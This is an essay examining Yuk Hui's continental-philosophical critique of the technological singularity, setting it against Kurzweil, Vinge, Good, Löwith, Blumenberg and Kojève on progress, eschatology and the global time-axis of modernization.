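# Yuk Hui and the continental critique of the technological singularity

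## What is the singularity, and who is Yuk Hui?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Physicists use the word "singularity" for a place where a quantity such as density becomes infinite and the usual equations stop working, as at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to human history in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the term in its present use, in a 1983 opinion article. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger readership with a popular book in 2005.

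Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong, has written against the singularity since at least 2017. He objects to it as a picture of the future in which every society is bound to converge on one line of technology, that of the modern West. Most sceptics instead think that the forecast is too bold or the date too early. How good Hui's objection is depends largely on which singularity he means, because people use the word for claims that have little to do with each other.

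### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, complained that people were mashing several ideas into "Singularity paste". His post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group he helped to found, separates the ideas of accelerating change, an event horizon and an intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the singularity as a coming period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life is never the same again. He estimates that the pace of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would hold about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years. He concedes that the growth would stay finite, and that the rupture would exist only for people who had not enhanced themselves. The Romanian news agency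 Mediafax reports in *„Profetul” singularității* that in his 2024 sequel Kurzweil still predicts that computers will reach human-level intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity will follow in 2045.

Vinge was more interested in where prediction fails. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point at which "our models must be discarded", and compares the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought science fiction writers had noticed this point early, when they tried to extrapolate carefully and could not see past it. Yudkowsky explains the difficulty with chess. To know where Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move next, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and about four years of that period remain.

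The intelligence explosion is a narrower claim that machines able to improve machines would set off a self-reinforcing rise in capability. It goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, and who reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Chalmers takes the intelligence explosion to be the core sense of "singularity", whether or not the machines also get faster or anything goes to infinity.

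The texts do not separate these claims as neatly as this classification does. Vinge quotes Good at length and calls the intellectual runaway the essence of the singularity, so his essay makes both a claim about prediction and a claim about machines. But the claims are distinct, and Yudkowsky points out that they support each other in their modest versions and contradict each other in their strong ones. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as far as 2099 assumes that we can see past the arrival of superhuman minds, which Vinge denies. They also assume that superhuman designers would not speed up the doubling, which Good's argument makes unlikely. Chalmers took the argument for an intelligence explosion seriously but thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive. Refuting Kurzweil's extrapolations therefore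 does not refute Good's argument.

Accounts of the singularity also differ on who becomes superintelligent. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) found acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account he examined. But the superintelligent beings were machines in some accounts and people who had merged with their technology in others. He blamed much of the confusion in public debate on critics and journalists who conflate these scenarios.

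The idea of merging people with machines belongs to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Declaration* (2009) lists ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to planet Earth as the limits to overcome, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the possible creation of superintelligent machines among the movement's themes. Wanting to transform humans in this way is different from forecasting an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil does both, while Vinge made the forecast and listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

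### Hui's training and books

Hui studied computer engineering at the University of Hong Kong before he turned to philosophy. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Goldsmiths College in London under Bernard Stiegler, according to the Berggruen Institute's biographical page *Yuk Hui*. Stiegler, a French philosopher, held that human beings have always formed themselves through their tools and external memory. Hui then took the habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at Leuphana University in Lüneburg. He taught there and at the Bauhaus University in Weimar, and is now professor of philosophy at Erasmus University Rotterdam.

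His first two books came out in 2016. *On the Existence of Digital Objects* is about what kind of thing a piece of data is. *The Question Concerning Technology in China* introduces most of the vocabulary he uses in his critique of the singularity. *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) is a philosophical history of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems in animals and machines, and *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021) and *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024) extend it to art and politics. *Post-Europe* also appeared in 2024, and *Kant Machine*, on Immanuel Kant's critical philosophy after AI, followed in 2026. His shorter essays and interviews matter as much here, because that is often where he mentions the singularity by name.

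Hui writes as a "continental" philosopher. English-speaking philosophers use this loose label for traditions that run from Kant and Hegel through Nietzsche and Heidegger to French thinkers such as Derrida, as opposed to the "analytic" style of most departments in Britain and America. The difference in method is easy to see on this subject. Chalmers numbers the premises of the argument for superintelligence so that an opponent can tell exactly which one to deny and what would follow from denying it. Hui rereads older philosophers to find out what had to happen in the history of thought before anyone could find such a future natural. His conclusions are mostly about how people frame the debate, and it takes some work to find out which premises, if any, they affect.

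The philosopher Martin Heidegger developed his lecture "The Question Concerning Technology" from talks he gave in 1949 and completed it in 1953. He argued that the essence of modern technology is a way in which things appear to us as resources, rather than any machine. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, for example, makes the river appear as a supply of water pressure, and in time everything, including people, appears as stock available for use. Heidegger called this way of appearing *Gestell*, usually translated "enframing", and the stock *Bestand*, or "standing reserve". He contrasted modern technology with the ancient Greek *technē*, the skill of the craftsman or artist, which he understood as a bringing forth.

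In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, an essay for the art journal e-flux, Hui (2017) adopts Heidegger's diagnosis and describes the present ecological crisis as standing reserve on a planetary scale. But he objects that Heidegger recognizes only two kinds of technics, the Greek and the modern, which leaves out whatever people in China, India or the Andes did with tools for several thousand years.

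Hui's idea that machines have their own mode of development comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, to whom *On the Existence of Digital Objects* pays homage. Simondon argued in 1958 that a technical object matures as its parts come to do several jobs at once. In an air-cooled engine, for instance, the fins on the cylinder only shed heat in early designs, but in later ones they also stiffen the metal. Fins can do both jobs whatever the designer's worldview. Simondon's idea thus keeps Hui from treating machines as mere expressions of a culture, but it also creates a problem for him, because the more a machine's form follows from how its parts work together, the less culture can determine it.

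### Cosmotechnics, technodiversity, monotechnology

Hui turns that tension into what Kant called an antinomy, a pair of opposed statements that both seem well founded. In his 2017 version, the thesis is that technology is universal among human beings, because people everywhere store memory outside their bodies, for example in writing, and let tools take over the work of their organs. The antithesis is that technology is not universal in this way, because particular cosmologies both enable and constrain it. A cosmology is an account of how the world is ordered and where humans stand in it.

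Cosmotechnics is his name for what the antithesis describes. In the same essay he provisionally defines it as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities", whether in craft or in art. On this view, a technique is a means to an end that also carries an idea of what the world is like and how one ought to live in it, and those ideas vary between cultures. Technodiversity is the existence, past or possible, of several ways of developing technology that cannot be reduced to one. Monotechnology is the condition in which one historical line of technology is taken for technology as such.

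His main example is the relation between two Chinese words, *dao* and *qi*. Dao is the way. Qi here means a tool or utensil, and is a different word from the *qi* (or *ch'i*) that means vital energy in Chinese medicine. An ancient commentary on the *Book of Changes* places dao "above forms" and qi "below forms". In 2017 Hui was wary of saying more, insisting that dao is neither a thing nor a concept. He spoke more freely in *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, a 2020 conversation with the editor Nathan Gardels for the magazine Noema, where he described dao as a life force that runs through all things and said that dao and qi belong together like "the soul and the machine, so to speak".

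The essay illustrates the pair with a story from the *Zhuangzi*, one of the founding books of Daoism. A butcher named Pao Ding cuts up cattle for a duke. An ordinary butcher hacks through bone and needs a new knife every month, while a good one cuts through tendons and needs a new knife every year. Pao Ding's knife is still sharp after nineteen years because he has learned how the animal is put together and guides the blade through the gaps. He tells the duke that he cares about dao, which goes beyond skill, and the duke replies that he now knows how to live. Hui concludes that nobody can perfect a technique by perfecting the tool, and that the story's author treated a question about butchery as a question about how to live.

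The story of Pao Ding illustrates well how differently people can understand technical work. It is weaker evidence for technodiversity, because his knife is an ordinary one. Hui himself says that the story is only one example from antiquity and that the relation of dao and qi changed with each crisis in Chinese history. After the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, he writes, Chinese thinkers discussed the relation widely but failed to resolve it, partly because they had a limited understanding of technology and partly because they were eager to find Chinese equivalents for Western terms.

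In the 2020 interview, Hui makes clear that monotechnology has little to do with who owns the machines. Gardels remarked that the chief products of a Chinese cosmotechnics so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui answered that a better algorithm for China's social credit system, or better 5G, would merely add to "the mono-technological culture of the present". He wants a new framework for what the West has understood as scientific progress, but he did not say what anyone would build within it. In the 2017 essay, he separates himself from traditionalists and says that his project does not refuse modern technology.

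### The critique and the question it raises

Hui argues that modernization spread one region's way of making and understanding technology over the whole planet, and that people came to mistake it for technology itself. History then looks like a single road, with some societies ahead and others behind, and the singularity at its end. In 2017 Hui listed the singularity, along with war and transhumanist dreams, among the temptations that follow the end of one-sided, Western-led globalization, and he called for refusing the "homogeneous technological future" that others present as the only option. In 2020 he opposed the "unified global system" that he associates with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and argued for bifurcation and fragmentation instead of convergence on "a quintessentially Western singularity". Both statements reflect a suspicion that the singularity is an old idea about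 the goal of history, restated in technical terms.

In 2007 Yudkowsky was already complaining about a cruder version of that suspicion, from people who picked up none of the three theses and dismissed the whole subject as "geek religion". Hui's version is far more learned, but it faces the same difficulty, which is that Good's argument does not mention the West, destiny, or the meaning of history. Good argues that if someone builds a machine better than people at designing machines, better machines will follow, and this would be as true in Shenzhen as in San Francisco. But Chalmers admits that the argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and a philosopher who doubts that technology is one thing may well doubt that intelligence is. So the question is whether Hui's critique defeats any premise in the technical case for very rapid AI progress, or only the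 stories that people tell around that case.

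## Is the singularity a secular version of the end of history?

People who compare the singularity with religion are usually thinking of eschatology, a doctrine of the last things in which history moves towards one final event that gives it meaning. For Christians, that event is the return of Christ and the Last Judgment. The comparison draws on an older dispute among German philosophers over the secularization thesis, the claim that modern ideas such as progress are religious ideas in worldly form. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) borrows from both sides of that dispute.

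### Löwith and Schmitt

Karl Löwith, a pupil of Heidegger, gave the thesis its best-known form in *Meaning in History* (1949). He asked why Europeans had come to expect history as a whole to move toward a goal.

*The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, Löwith's short paper condensing the book, starts with the Greeks, who in his account expected no such thing. They saw a fixed order in the heavens and a cycle of growth and decay on earth, and understood history on the same pattern. Even Polybius, who presented all events as leading up to Rome's domination of the world, believed that constitutions replace one another in a natural cycle. He admired the Roman general Scipio for saying, as Carthage fell, that Rome would one day meet the same doom.

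Jews and Christians saw history as a story of salvation and read the past as preparation for a future goal. The end they expected was both a *finis*, where the story stops, and a *telos*, the purpose it fulfils. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain draws the same contrast in *Philosophy of History*, but he welcomes the discovery that time has a direction as "a crucial acquisition for human thought".

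Löwith places the modern turn between two French books. Bishop Bossuet's *Discourse on Universal History* (1681) covers history from the creation to Charlemagne and presents all of it as directed by God's providence. Voltaire took up the story at Charlemagne in a work of 1756, replaced God's will with human will and reason, and invented the phrase "philosophy of history". His book became a refutation of Bossuet, but in Löwith's view Voltaire and his successors kept Bossuet's most important assumption, that history as a whole will be fulfilled in the future. Löwith reports that the French socialist Proudhon later replaced God openly, explaining providence as the "collective instinct" of society and wanting human beings to take over the direction of their affairs from God. Löwith concludes that people who hope for a better world are "still Jews and Christians", whatever they call themselves.

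The jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, made a parallel claim about politics in 1922, writing that "all significant concepts of the modern theory of the state are secularized theological concepts". His best-known example is the sovereign who suspends the law in an emergency, much as God suspends the laws of nature in a miracle. Schmitt's claim concerns authority and does not depend on where history is going. It bears on the singularity mainly where people expect a superintelligence to govern. In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, Hui (2025) ascribes such a vision to the neoreactionaries, an anti-democratic current around the programmer Curtis Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land. In that vision, planning by a greater intelligence replaces human politics. Löwith's thesis is more relevant to claims about accelerating progress.

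### Blumenberg's reply

Hans Blumenberg, a younger German philosopher, attacked the secularization thesis at a congress in 1962 and then in a 1966 book, translated as *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983). His translator, Robert Wallace, says that by then German scholars treated Löwith's account of progress as conventional wisdom. Wallace explains that the account was gloomy because Löwith increasingly favoured the cyclical cosmos of the Stoics rather than a return to Christianity, so he saw belief in progress as a late result of the mistake Europeans had made when they gave up the ancient view of nature.

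Blumenberg notes that "secularization" was a legal term for the seizure of church property, above all in 1803, when the German princes divided many bishoprics among themselves. He thinks the historical thesis still has the form of a charge of theft, so its supporters have to identify the stolen property, show that Christianity owned it first, and show that someone else removed it. He agrees that the modern age is unthinkable without Christianity, but he does not think this is enough to prove the charge.

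He argues that eschatology and the idea of progress have different structures. In an eschatology, the end breaks into history from outside. A believer in progress extends something already at work in the present into a future that belongs to the same history. The two ideas also differ in mood. By the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians associated the last things more with "terror and dread" than with hope, which counts against the claim by Löwith's supporters that Christian hope turned into worldly hope. People who fear the Last Judgment have little reason to work on a science that will take a hundred years to produce results.

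Blumenberg also offers another account of where the idea of progress came from. Astronomers had learned that their results became more accurate as observations accumulated over periods longer than any one life. Descartes and others described methods that many people could follow, each adding to what the others had found. Seventeenth-century writers quarrelled over whether modern literature could equal that of the ancients. People then generalized from such cases to history as a whole. Even the idea of infinite progress, which looks like a divine attribute transferred to the world, began in disappointment. Descartes had expected to complete physics and medicine in his own lifetime, and when quick results did not come, people extended the work without limit.

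Blumenberg argues that the secularization thesis seems so plausible because Christian theologians had accustomed people to asking very large questions, such as what the whole of history is for. When people stopped believing the Christian answers, they kept the questions, and modern philosophers felt obliged to supply new answers. He calls this "reoccupation". The new answer addresses the same question as the old one, though its content may come from elsewhere.

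He finds the same process at the beginning of Christianity, when the Church Fathers had to address Greek questions about the cosmos that the Bible had not equipped them to answer. They made the same accusation of theft, this time against the Greeks. Augustine compared the truths in pagan philosophy to the gold and silver the Israelites carried out of Egypt, and told Christians to take those truths from their unlawful owners.

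Löwith replied that Blumenberg was inconsistent to demand proof that an identical substance had passed from theology into modern thought while denying that history contains such substances. The dispute has continued since. Detlaf, in *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*, defends Löwith on this point, while Gordon (2019), in *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, asks how to build on Blumenberg without repeating his errors. VoegelinView's *Modernity and Secularization Pt 1* points out that Blumenberg was not trying to justify a religion of progress. His account of where the idea of progress came from can therefore be right even if Kurzweil's predictions are wrong.

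### The end of history in Hegel, Kojève and Fukuyama

The end of history, a narrower idea than progress, is the idea that history's basic conflicts reach a final settlement. Its modern form goes back to Hegel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève* describes human history, in Hegel's view, as the history of thought trying to understand itself and its relation to the world. That effort can succeed, after which events would go on but people would no longer discover new principles in them. Hegel was finishing his *Phenomenology of Spirit* at Jena in October 1806 when he saw Napoleon ride through the town, the day before the French defeated the Prussian army nearby. Scholars still disagree about whether Hegel believed that history had ended.

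Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré in Paris, had no such doubts, and he made the idea famous in a seminar on the *Phenomenology* between 1933 and 1939. Groys's *Romantic bureaucracy* lists Georges Bataille, Jacques Lacan and Raymond Aron among the regular listeners. For Kojève, desire drives history, above all the human desire for recognition by others. In a passage quoted in *Geoff Boucher at "Legacy of Hegel" Seminar, 20 November 1998* (Boucher, 1998), he says that the action that arises from this desire "engenders History".

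In Kojève's account, a master forces a slave to recognize him but gains little from it, because he does not respect the slave. The slave meanwhile transforms the world through work and eventually demands recognition too. Only the "universal and homogeneous state" can settle the conflict, because in it every citizen recognizes every other as an equal. Once people have this recognition, they have no reason left for the kind of action that makes history. Groys stresses that Kojève did not expect historical processes to stop.

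Kojève changed his mind about when history ended. *Kojève's letter to Stalin*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy, reports that he first saw Napoleon's empire as the earliest modern version of this state. On the eve of the Second World War, he decided that Hegel had been wrong by a century and that Stalin marked the end. He discussed the question again in January 1968, a few months before his death, in an interview that Hui quotes in 2025. Hui introduces the passage with the claim about Stalin, but in it Kojève goes on to say that after the war he understood that Hegel had been right about 1806. In his view, the provinces had merely fallen into line since then, and the Chinese revolution had only brought the Napoleonic Code to China. He then asked whether his interviewer had noticed that, in the famous acceleration of history, "as it speeds up, historical movement advances less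 and less".

That remark challenges the idea that acceleration is a sign that something unprecedented is near. On Kojève's view, faster change may only mean that the rest of the world is catching up more quickly with a settlement that people reached long ago. Like Kojève, Hui distinguishes faster change from change in a new direction. In 2023 he says that advocates of acceleration should remember from school physics that acceleration is a change in velocity, which includes direction as well as speed. A car that turns a corner at a steady speed is therefore accelerating.

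Kojève's remark does not rule out the singularity, however. When he said that nothing had happened since 1806, he meant that nobody had found a better political principle than equal recognition among human beings. Machines more capable than their makers might raise a conflict that the state he described does not settle. They might demand recognition, or allow a few people to rule without needing recognition from anyone else.

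Francis Fukuyama, then an official in the US State Department, brought the idea to a wide public in a 1989 article and a 1992 book. He drew on Kojève and argued that liberal democracy had no serious rival left as a form of government. In 2025 Hui linked Fukuyama's thesis to the belief that open markets bring political freedom, which seemed to triumph when the Berlin Wall fell and again when China joined the World Trade Organization. He thinks the 2024 American election freed political thought from the thesis.

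Yet in the same essay Hui says he is increasingly convinced that we need Hegel's concepts of world history and world spirit to understand the modern epoch, and he calls Trump's victory something that one could only expect from that standpoint. He says he wants to find out how people can avoid becoming "mere elements of the dialectical algorithm". But by explaining an election as part of a necessary world process, he still uses some of the ideas he wants others to give up.

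### Hui's essay of 2023

Hui published his essay on ChatGPT seven months after the program's release. He describes a growing panic in which climate collapse and a revolt of the robots merge into one picture of the end times, and he uses Löwith to explain it. He slips when he describes the secularized philosophies of history as running "from Hegel to Burckhardt", because Wallace counts the historian Jacob Burckhardt among the critics of progress whom Löwith admired. Otherwise Hui follows Löwith closely, writing that the goal of history makes something transcendent part of this world, whether that goal is the second coming of Christ or humanity's own rise to godhood. He grants that this Abrahamic way of imagining time has produced profound reflections on human existence, but he thinks it hinders understanding of the future.

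He then turns to Blumenberg, who worried that seeing the modern age as disguised theology would make people miss what is new about it. Hui similarly worries that eschatological imagery, old stereotypes of machines and industry propaganda hide AI's novelty and significance.

If Blumenberg's worry is sound, a critic can't dismiss the singularity just by calling it the Last Judgment with computers, as Löwith's argument alone would allow, because that critic has also failed to look at the machines. Hui accepts this consequence. He calls the singularity "a myth", and a misleading and harmful one when people present it as the near future. In the next sentence he says that associating it with theology or eschatology "doesn't contribute anything to the understanding of artificial intelligence or its future".

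Hui calls the singularity a myth because machines, he argues, had mastered only form and would have to deal with content before they could move towards a singularity. He therefore cannot mean that it is false because it resembles a religious story. He also writes that it remains a myth "so far". That is a judgement about the state of AI in 2023, so anyone who disagrees should answer with evidence about AI, not with arguments about whether Löwith was right about Voltaire.

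The label "eschatology" is still useful for describing how people behave. Hui observes that transhumanist optimists and cultural pessimists both expect an apocalyptic end. Both also assume that machines should imitate human beings, so one side works to replace people and the other waits for it to happen. Companies announce the end of one job after another, and people come to live in what Hui calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. He compares this with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's account of alcoholism, in which each glass becomes the reason for the next until the drinker hits bottom.

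A sociologist could test much of this, for instance by comparing the investments of firms that expect full automation with those of other firms. But it is hard to reconcile with the word "myth", because a prophecy that fulfils itself comes true. Hui could then object that the companies could have chosen otherwise, or that what they are bringing about is bad, but he could no longer say that they were mistaken about what was coming.

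Hui makes three proposals at the end of the essay. The first is to suspend our habit of picturing machines as imitation humans, rather than the development of AI. The second is to understand our present technology well enough to fit it to different ways of life. The third returns to Löwith's theme, asking people to stop repeating an apocalyptic view of history and to "liberate reason from its fateful path towards an apocalyptic end". Hui finds the most secular form of this view in Kojève and Fukuyama. Neither expected a catastrophe, so by "apocalyptic" he seems to mean any view on which history has a final stage.

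Blumenberg gives a better reason for the third proposal than any in Hui's essay. If history had a final goal, he argues, those who believed they knew it could claim the right to use everyone else as a mere means to it. Infinite progress gives nobody that right, because no generation can claim to be the one for which the others existed. But Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation suggests that the liberation would be difficult. If people go on asking where history is heading, refuting one answer only makes room for another. Blumenberg allowed that people might get rid of such a question altogether, but he thought reason alone could not do it.

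### Comparing four endings

Löwith and Blumenberg disagreed about particular features of progress and eschatology, and the singularity should also be examined feature by feature. The table compares Christian eschatology and Kojève's end of history with Kurzweil's forecast and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

| | Christian eschatology | Kojève | Kurzweil | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
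| Direction | From creation to judgment | From mastery and slavery to equal recognition | Through six epochs of increasing order | None for history; machines improve once machines can design machines |
| One final event | The return of Christ and the Last Judgment | Already past, in 1806 (for a time he said Stalin) | The singularity in 2045, with a further epoch after it | The first ultraintelligent machine, which starts a process of unknown length |
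| Universal reach | The living and the dead | One state for all peoples | All humanity, then the universe | One machine in one place can start it |
| Salvation or ruin | Salvation for some, damnation for others | Satisfaction, but "Man" disappears | Release from the limits of the body | Either, depending on control |
| Inevitability | God has promised it | The logic of history requires it | A law of evolution requires it | Only if someone builds the machine |

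Kurzweil comes closest to the religious pattern. In *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics* (2020), the philosopher Andrés Vaccari calls the singularity an "End of History narrative" and quotes some of the passages that fit this description. Kurzweil promises that "our mortality will be in our own hands" and describes the spread of intelligence beyond Earth as "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". Such a destiny is a *telos* in Löwith's sense, a purpose that earlier events serve.

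Even so, Kurzweil argues by extending trends that he believes are already visible, which Blumenberg considered characteristic of progress but not of eschatology. In Kurzweil's account, human engineers bring the change about without intervention from outside, and more history follows. It is reasonable to say that Kurzweil answers an old religious question, as Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation would suggest. Löwith's stronger claim, that the answer itself descends from Christian teaching, would need evidence about where Kurzweil got it, and even that evidence would not show whether his forecast is correct.

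Vinge's version also resembles eschatology in that he declines to describe life after the singularity. Blumenberg notes that people who expect the end at any moment can leave the promised salvation almost undefined. In their view, everything will be different, and anyone who asks how has already missed the chance to take part. But Blumenberg traces their vagueness to how unbearable they find the present. Vinge's rests on an argument about the limits of prediction, which readers can assess without knowing anything about his hopes.

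The comparison with Kojève is less helpful than the phrase "end of history" suggests. Kojève and Kurzweil both describe an inevitable outcome that includes everyone, but Kurzweil expects almost everything to change after the singularity, while Kojève expects no fundamental change after history ends. Their accounts of what happens to human beings are closer. Kojève says in a footnote to his lectures that "Man" in the full sense disappears at the end of history, while the human animal lives on in harmony with nature. In his account, people stop being human because they have nothing left to fight for, whereas Kurzweil's people are still striving and leave their biology behind because they want more than it can give them.

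Good's argument lacks nearly all of these features. You can accept his inference that better designers would build better machines without believing that history has a purpose, that anyone will build the first machine, or that the result will be good. Even Polybius, who thought that every power meets its end, could have accepted it, and he would have seen an intelligence explosion as another reversal of fortune.

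Good's paper goes beyond this inference. It says that human survival depends on building the machine early, and that one will more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. It also calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Survival through the machine sounds like salvation, and a last invention is a *finis* of a kind. But the inference does not depend on any of these remarks. The twentieth century ended without such a machine, which refuted Good's forecast but not his conditional. His proviso about docility also makes the happy ending depend on a technical problem that people may fail to solve.

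A defender of the eschatological reading could reply that the word "better" brings a direction back in, but that direction applies only to machines. We can say that one chess program is stronger than another if we have a way of comparing chess programs, without assuming a goal for civilization. The argument assumes, as Chalmers admits, that we can also compare intelligence in general. If we can't, Good's concept of intelligence is flawed, but showing this doesn't require any reference to Christianity.

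The argument resembles eschatology again when people drop Good's "if". Executives do this when they treat the machine as certain to arrive, and so do officials who conclude that their country must build it because somebody will. "Eschatology" is a fair name for the inevitability they add to the argument, although they may add it for commercial or military reasons unrelated to theology.

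## How did one line of technology come to stand for everyone's future?

Hui also makes a historical argument against the singularity, which would hold even if Löwith were wrong about the origins of progress. In several texts from 2017 to 2025, he explains how the technology of one region became the measure of how far every society has come. His argument begins with European colonization and ends with the singularity, and its later steps are less secure than its earlier ones.

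### How one form of knowledge spread

In the essay *On the Persistence of the Non-modern* (about 2021), Hui distinguishes modernity from modernization. He defines modernity as a break in how Europeans produced knowledge, beginning in the sixteenth century. Modernization is the later process that made this way of knowing universal, as colonizers with better ships and guns carried it to other continents. Because Europeans were breaking with their own past and people elsewhere met the results from outside, Hui doubts that there was ever a "Chinese modernity" or a "Japanese modernity", although both countries modernized.

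An attitude to nature spread too. The anthropologist Philippe Descola calls it "naturalism", the view that nature is the opposite of culture and that people should master it. Hui repeats a story that Descola found in the diary of the writer Henri Michaux, who travelled down the Amazon in 1928. A young woman on Michaux's boat had travelled through the jungle from Manaus. When she walked into a well-planted park in the city of Belém, she sighed with relief at seeing nature at last.

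By the 1920s the Science Society of China had a song about mastering nature, with words by Hu Shi, one of the best-known Chinese intellectuals of the century. In Yuk Hui's translation, the singers refuse to worship nature and promise to "beat him, boil him" until he pushes their wagons and delivers their letters. Hui contrasts this with older Confucian and Daoist thought, which looked to nature for meaning.

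The song is less foreign than he suggests. Its line about the constancy of heaven comes from Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, who argued in the same chapter that it is better to control what heaven provides than to sing its praises. Hu Shi had studied philosophy in New York under John Dewey. He may have learned his attitude to nature from teachers and books, which would mean that the attitude could reach China without machines.

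Hui thinks machines themselves helped make one line of technology stand for everyone's future, because technology carries a form of knowledge with it. He draws on the historian Arnold Toynbee, who observed that East Asian societies turned Europeans away in the sixteenth century because the Europeans wanted to export their religion along with their technology. In the nineteenth century Europeans offered the technology alone, and East Asians accepted it as a neutral force that their own thought could direct. Hui calls this view of technology naive. In *Planetary Thinking*, an interview in the art journal Kunstkritikk, he says the modernization that followed made traditional thought seem so irrelevant that anyone who asks how Confucian ethics applies to sex robots sounds ridiculous.

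### The global time-axis

Once many societies use the same kind of technology, people can rank them by how much of it they have. Hui cites Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, who thought it unproductive to compare Chinese and Western technology this way, as if both followed a single line of development and one led before the other overtook it.

In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, Hui (2019) calls this track the "global time-axis", a single scale set by European modernity on which all societies are ahead or behind. He describes modernization as synchronization because it fits histories with their own turning points into one sequence. A historian who asks why China had no industrial revolution in 1800 assumes this scale, as does an official who says his country is thirty years behind.

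Hui thinks the West can lose its lead. He cites Japan, which defeated Russia in the war of 1904–5 with techniques it had learned from Europeans. The spread of technology made European modernity the standard for everyone, but it also ended the West's exclusive possession of modern technology. In 2019 he saw the same thing happening in Shenzhen, which had become China's Silicon Valley. A country that overtakes the West in this way is still advancing along the same line of technological development.

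Hui finds a philosophical statement of this process in a lecture by Heidegger, "The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking". Heidegger wrote there that philosophy was ending in "the beginning of the world-civilization based upon Western European thinking". Hui dates the sentence to 1967 in one essay and to 1964, the correct year, in the other. As he explained in his 2020 interview with Gardels, the German word for "end" can also mean completion, so Heidegger was not predicting that philosophers would stop doing philosophy.

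For Heidegger, Western philosophy from Plato onwards had tried to explain everything that exists in terms that let people account for it and arrange it. The modern sciences now do this far better than philosophers could, and Heidegger expected cybernetics to coordinate them. In his view, philosophy had ended because it had achieved its aim, and the result was a technical order that covers the planet. Hui uses this to argue that this way of thinking crossed the oceans along with engines and railways. If Heidegger is right, Hui writes, nobody can get beyond this world civilization by ignoring it, and a dialogue between cultures that leaves out technology will change little.

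Heidegger interprets the history of philosophy without giving evidence about how engineers in India or China think. An idea also does not have to keep the character of the place it came from. Europeans use numerals that came from India, but this does not commit them to Indian metaphysics. Hui would have to show that modern technology differs from numerals in this respect. His best evidence is that people in modernized countries neglect traditional thought, but they may do so for many reasons, including that schools stopped teaching it.

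### Where the axis ends

In 2017 Hui wrote that a belief in technological progress "towards the singularity" sustains the global time-axis. In 2019 he said that the axis is moving towards an apocalyptic end, which he variously called the technological singularity, the intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence. In the later essay on the non-modern he traced the whole axis from the pre-modern through the modern and the postmodern to the apocalypse.

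This is the weakest part of the argument. Ranking societies on a scale requires a direction, but not an endpoint. We can rank countries by average income without believing in a highest possible income. The three names also stand for different claims. Kurzweil's singularity comes at the end of a historical sequence that includes all of humanity, but neither an intelligence explosion nor superintelligence provides a way to rank Japan and Peru in 1850.

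Hui could reply that he is describing how people use the words, and he is often right about that. Politicians do talk about superintelligence as a finish line. The history of colonization explains why they think of the future as a race, but it does not show whether machines can become superintelligent.

In the interview, Hui explained why he called the singularity "quintessentially Western". Western philosophers, he said, could think of the absolute as a final reality towards which knowledge advances, as Hegel did. Daoists thought it senseless to ask for the biggest thing, the smallest thing or the endpoint, because dao always goes beyond them. Chinese thought is therefore "less teleological". On this account, the singularity is Western because it is a point of convergence, and people who grew up with the *Zhuangzi* would have been slower to expect one.

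Chinese thinkers did sometimes describe history as moving towards a goal, however. He Xiu, a Confucian commentator of the second century, wrote of three ages that lead from disorder to great peace. Kang Youwei, a reformer who died in 1927, developed the scheme into a vision of one world state without nations or private families. Kang had read about Western ideas of evolution, but the three ages predate them. Hui himself says that every generalization this broad has exceptions. This exception matters because Kang's state looks rather like Kojève's, which suggests that a Chinese tradition could have produced its own end of history.

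### Acceleration as a change of direction

In 2019 Hui rejected both slowing technology down, which he associates with the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, and accelerationism, the view that capitalism or technology should be sped up to break through to something new. The French socialist Henri de Saint-Simon had hoped that faster industry and better transport would make socialism possible by spreading goods more evenly. Hui answers that a good railway network may reinforce inequality because it also distributes capital more efficiently, in which case more speed takes society further along the same line.

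His alternative rests on the point from school physics that he made again in 2023, that a turn is an acceleration too. Mean acceleration is

a = (v₂ − v₁)/t

where v₁ is the velocity at the start, v₂ is the velocity at the end, and t is the time between them. (The essay misprints the formula as a = v1-v2/t, which reverses the two velocities and divides only one of them by the time.) Velocity is a vector, so its direction counts as well as its size.

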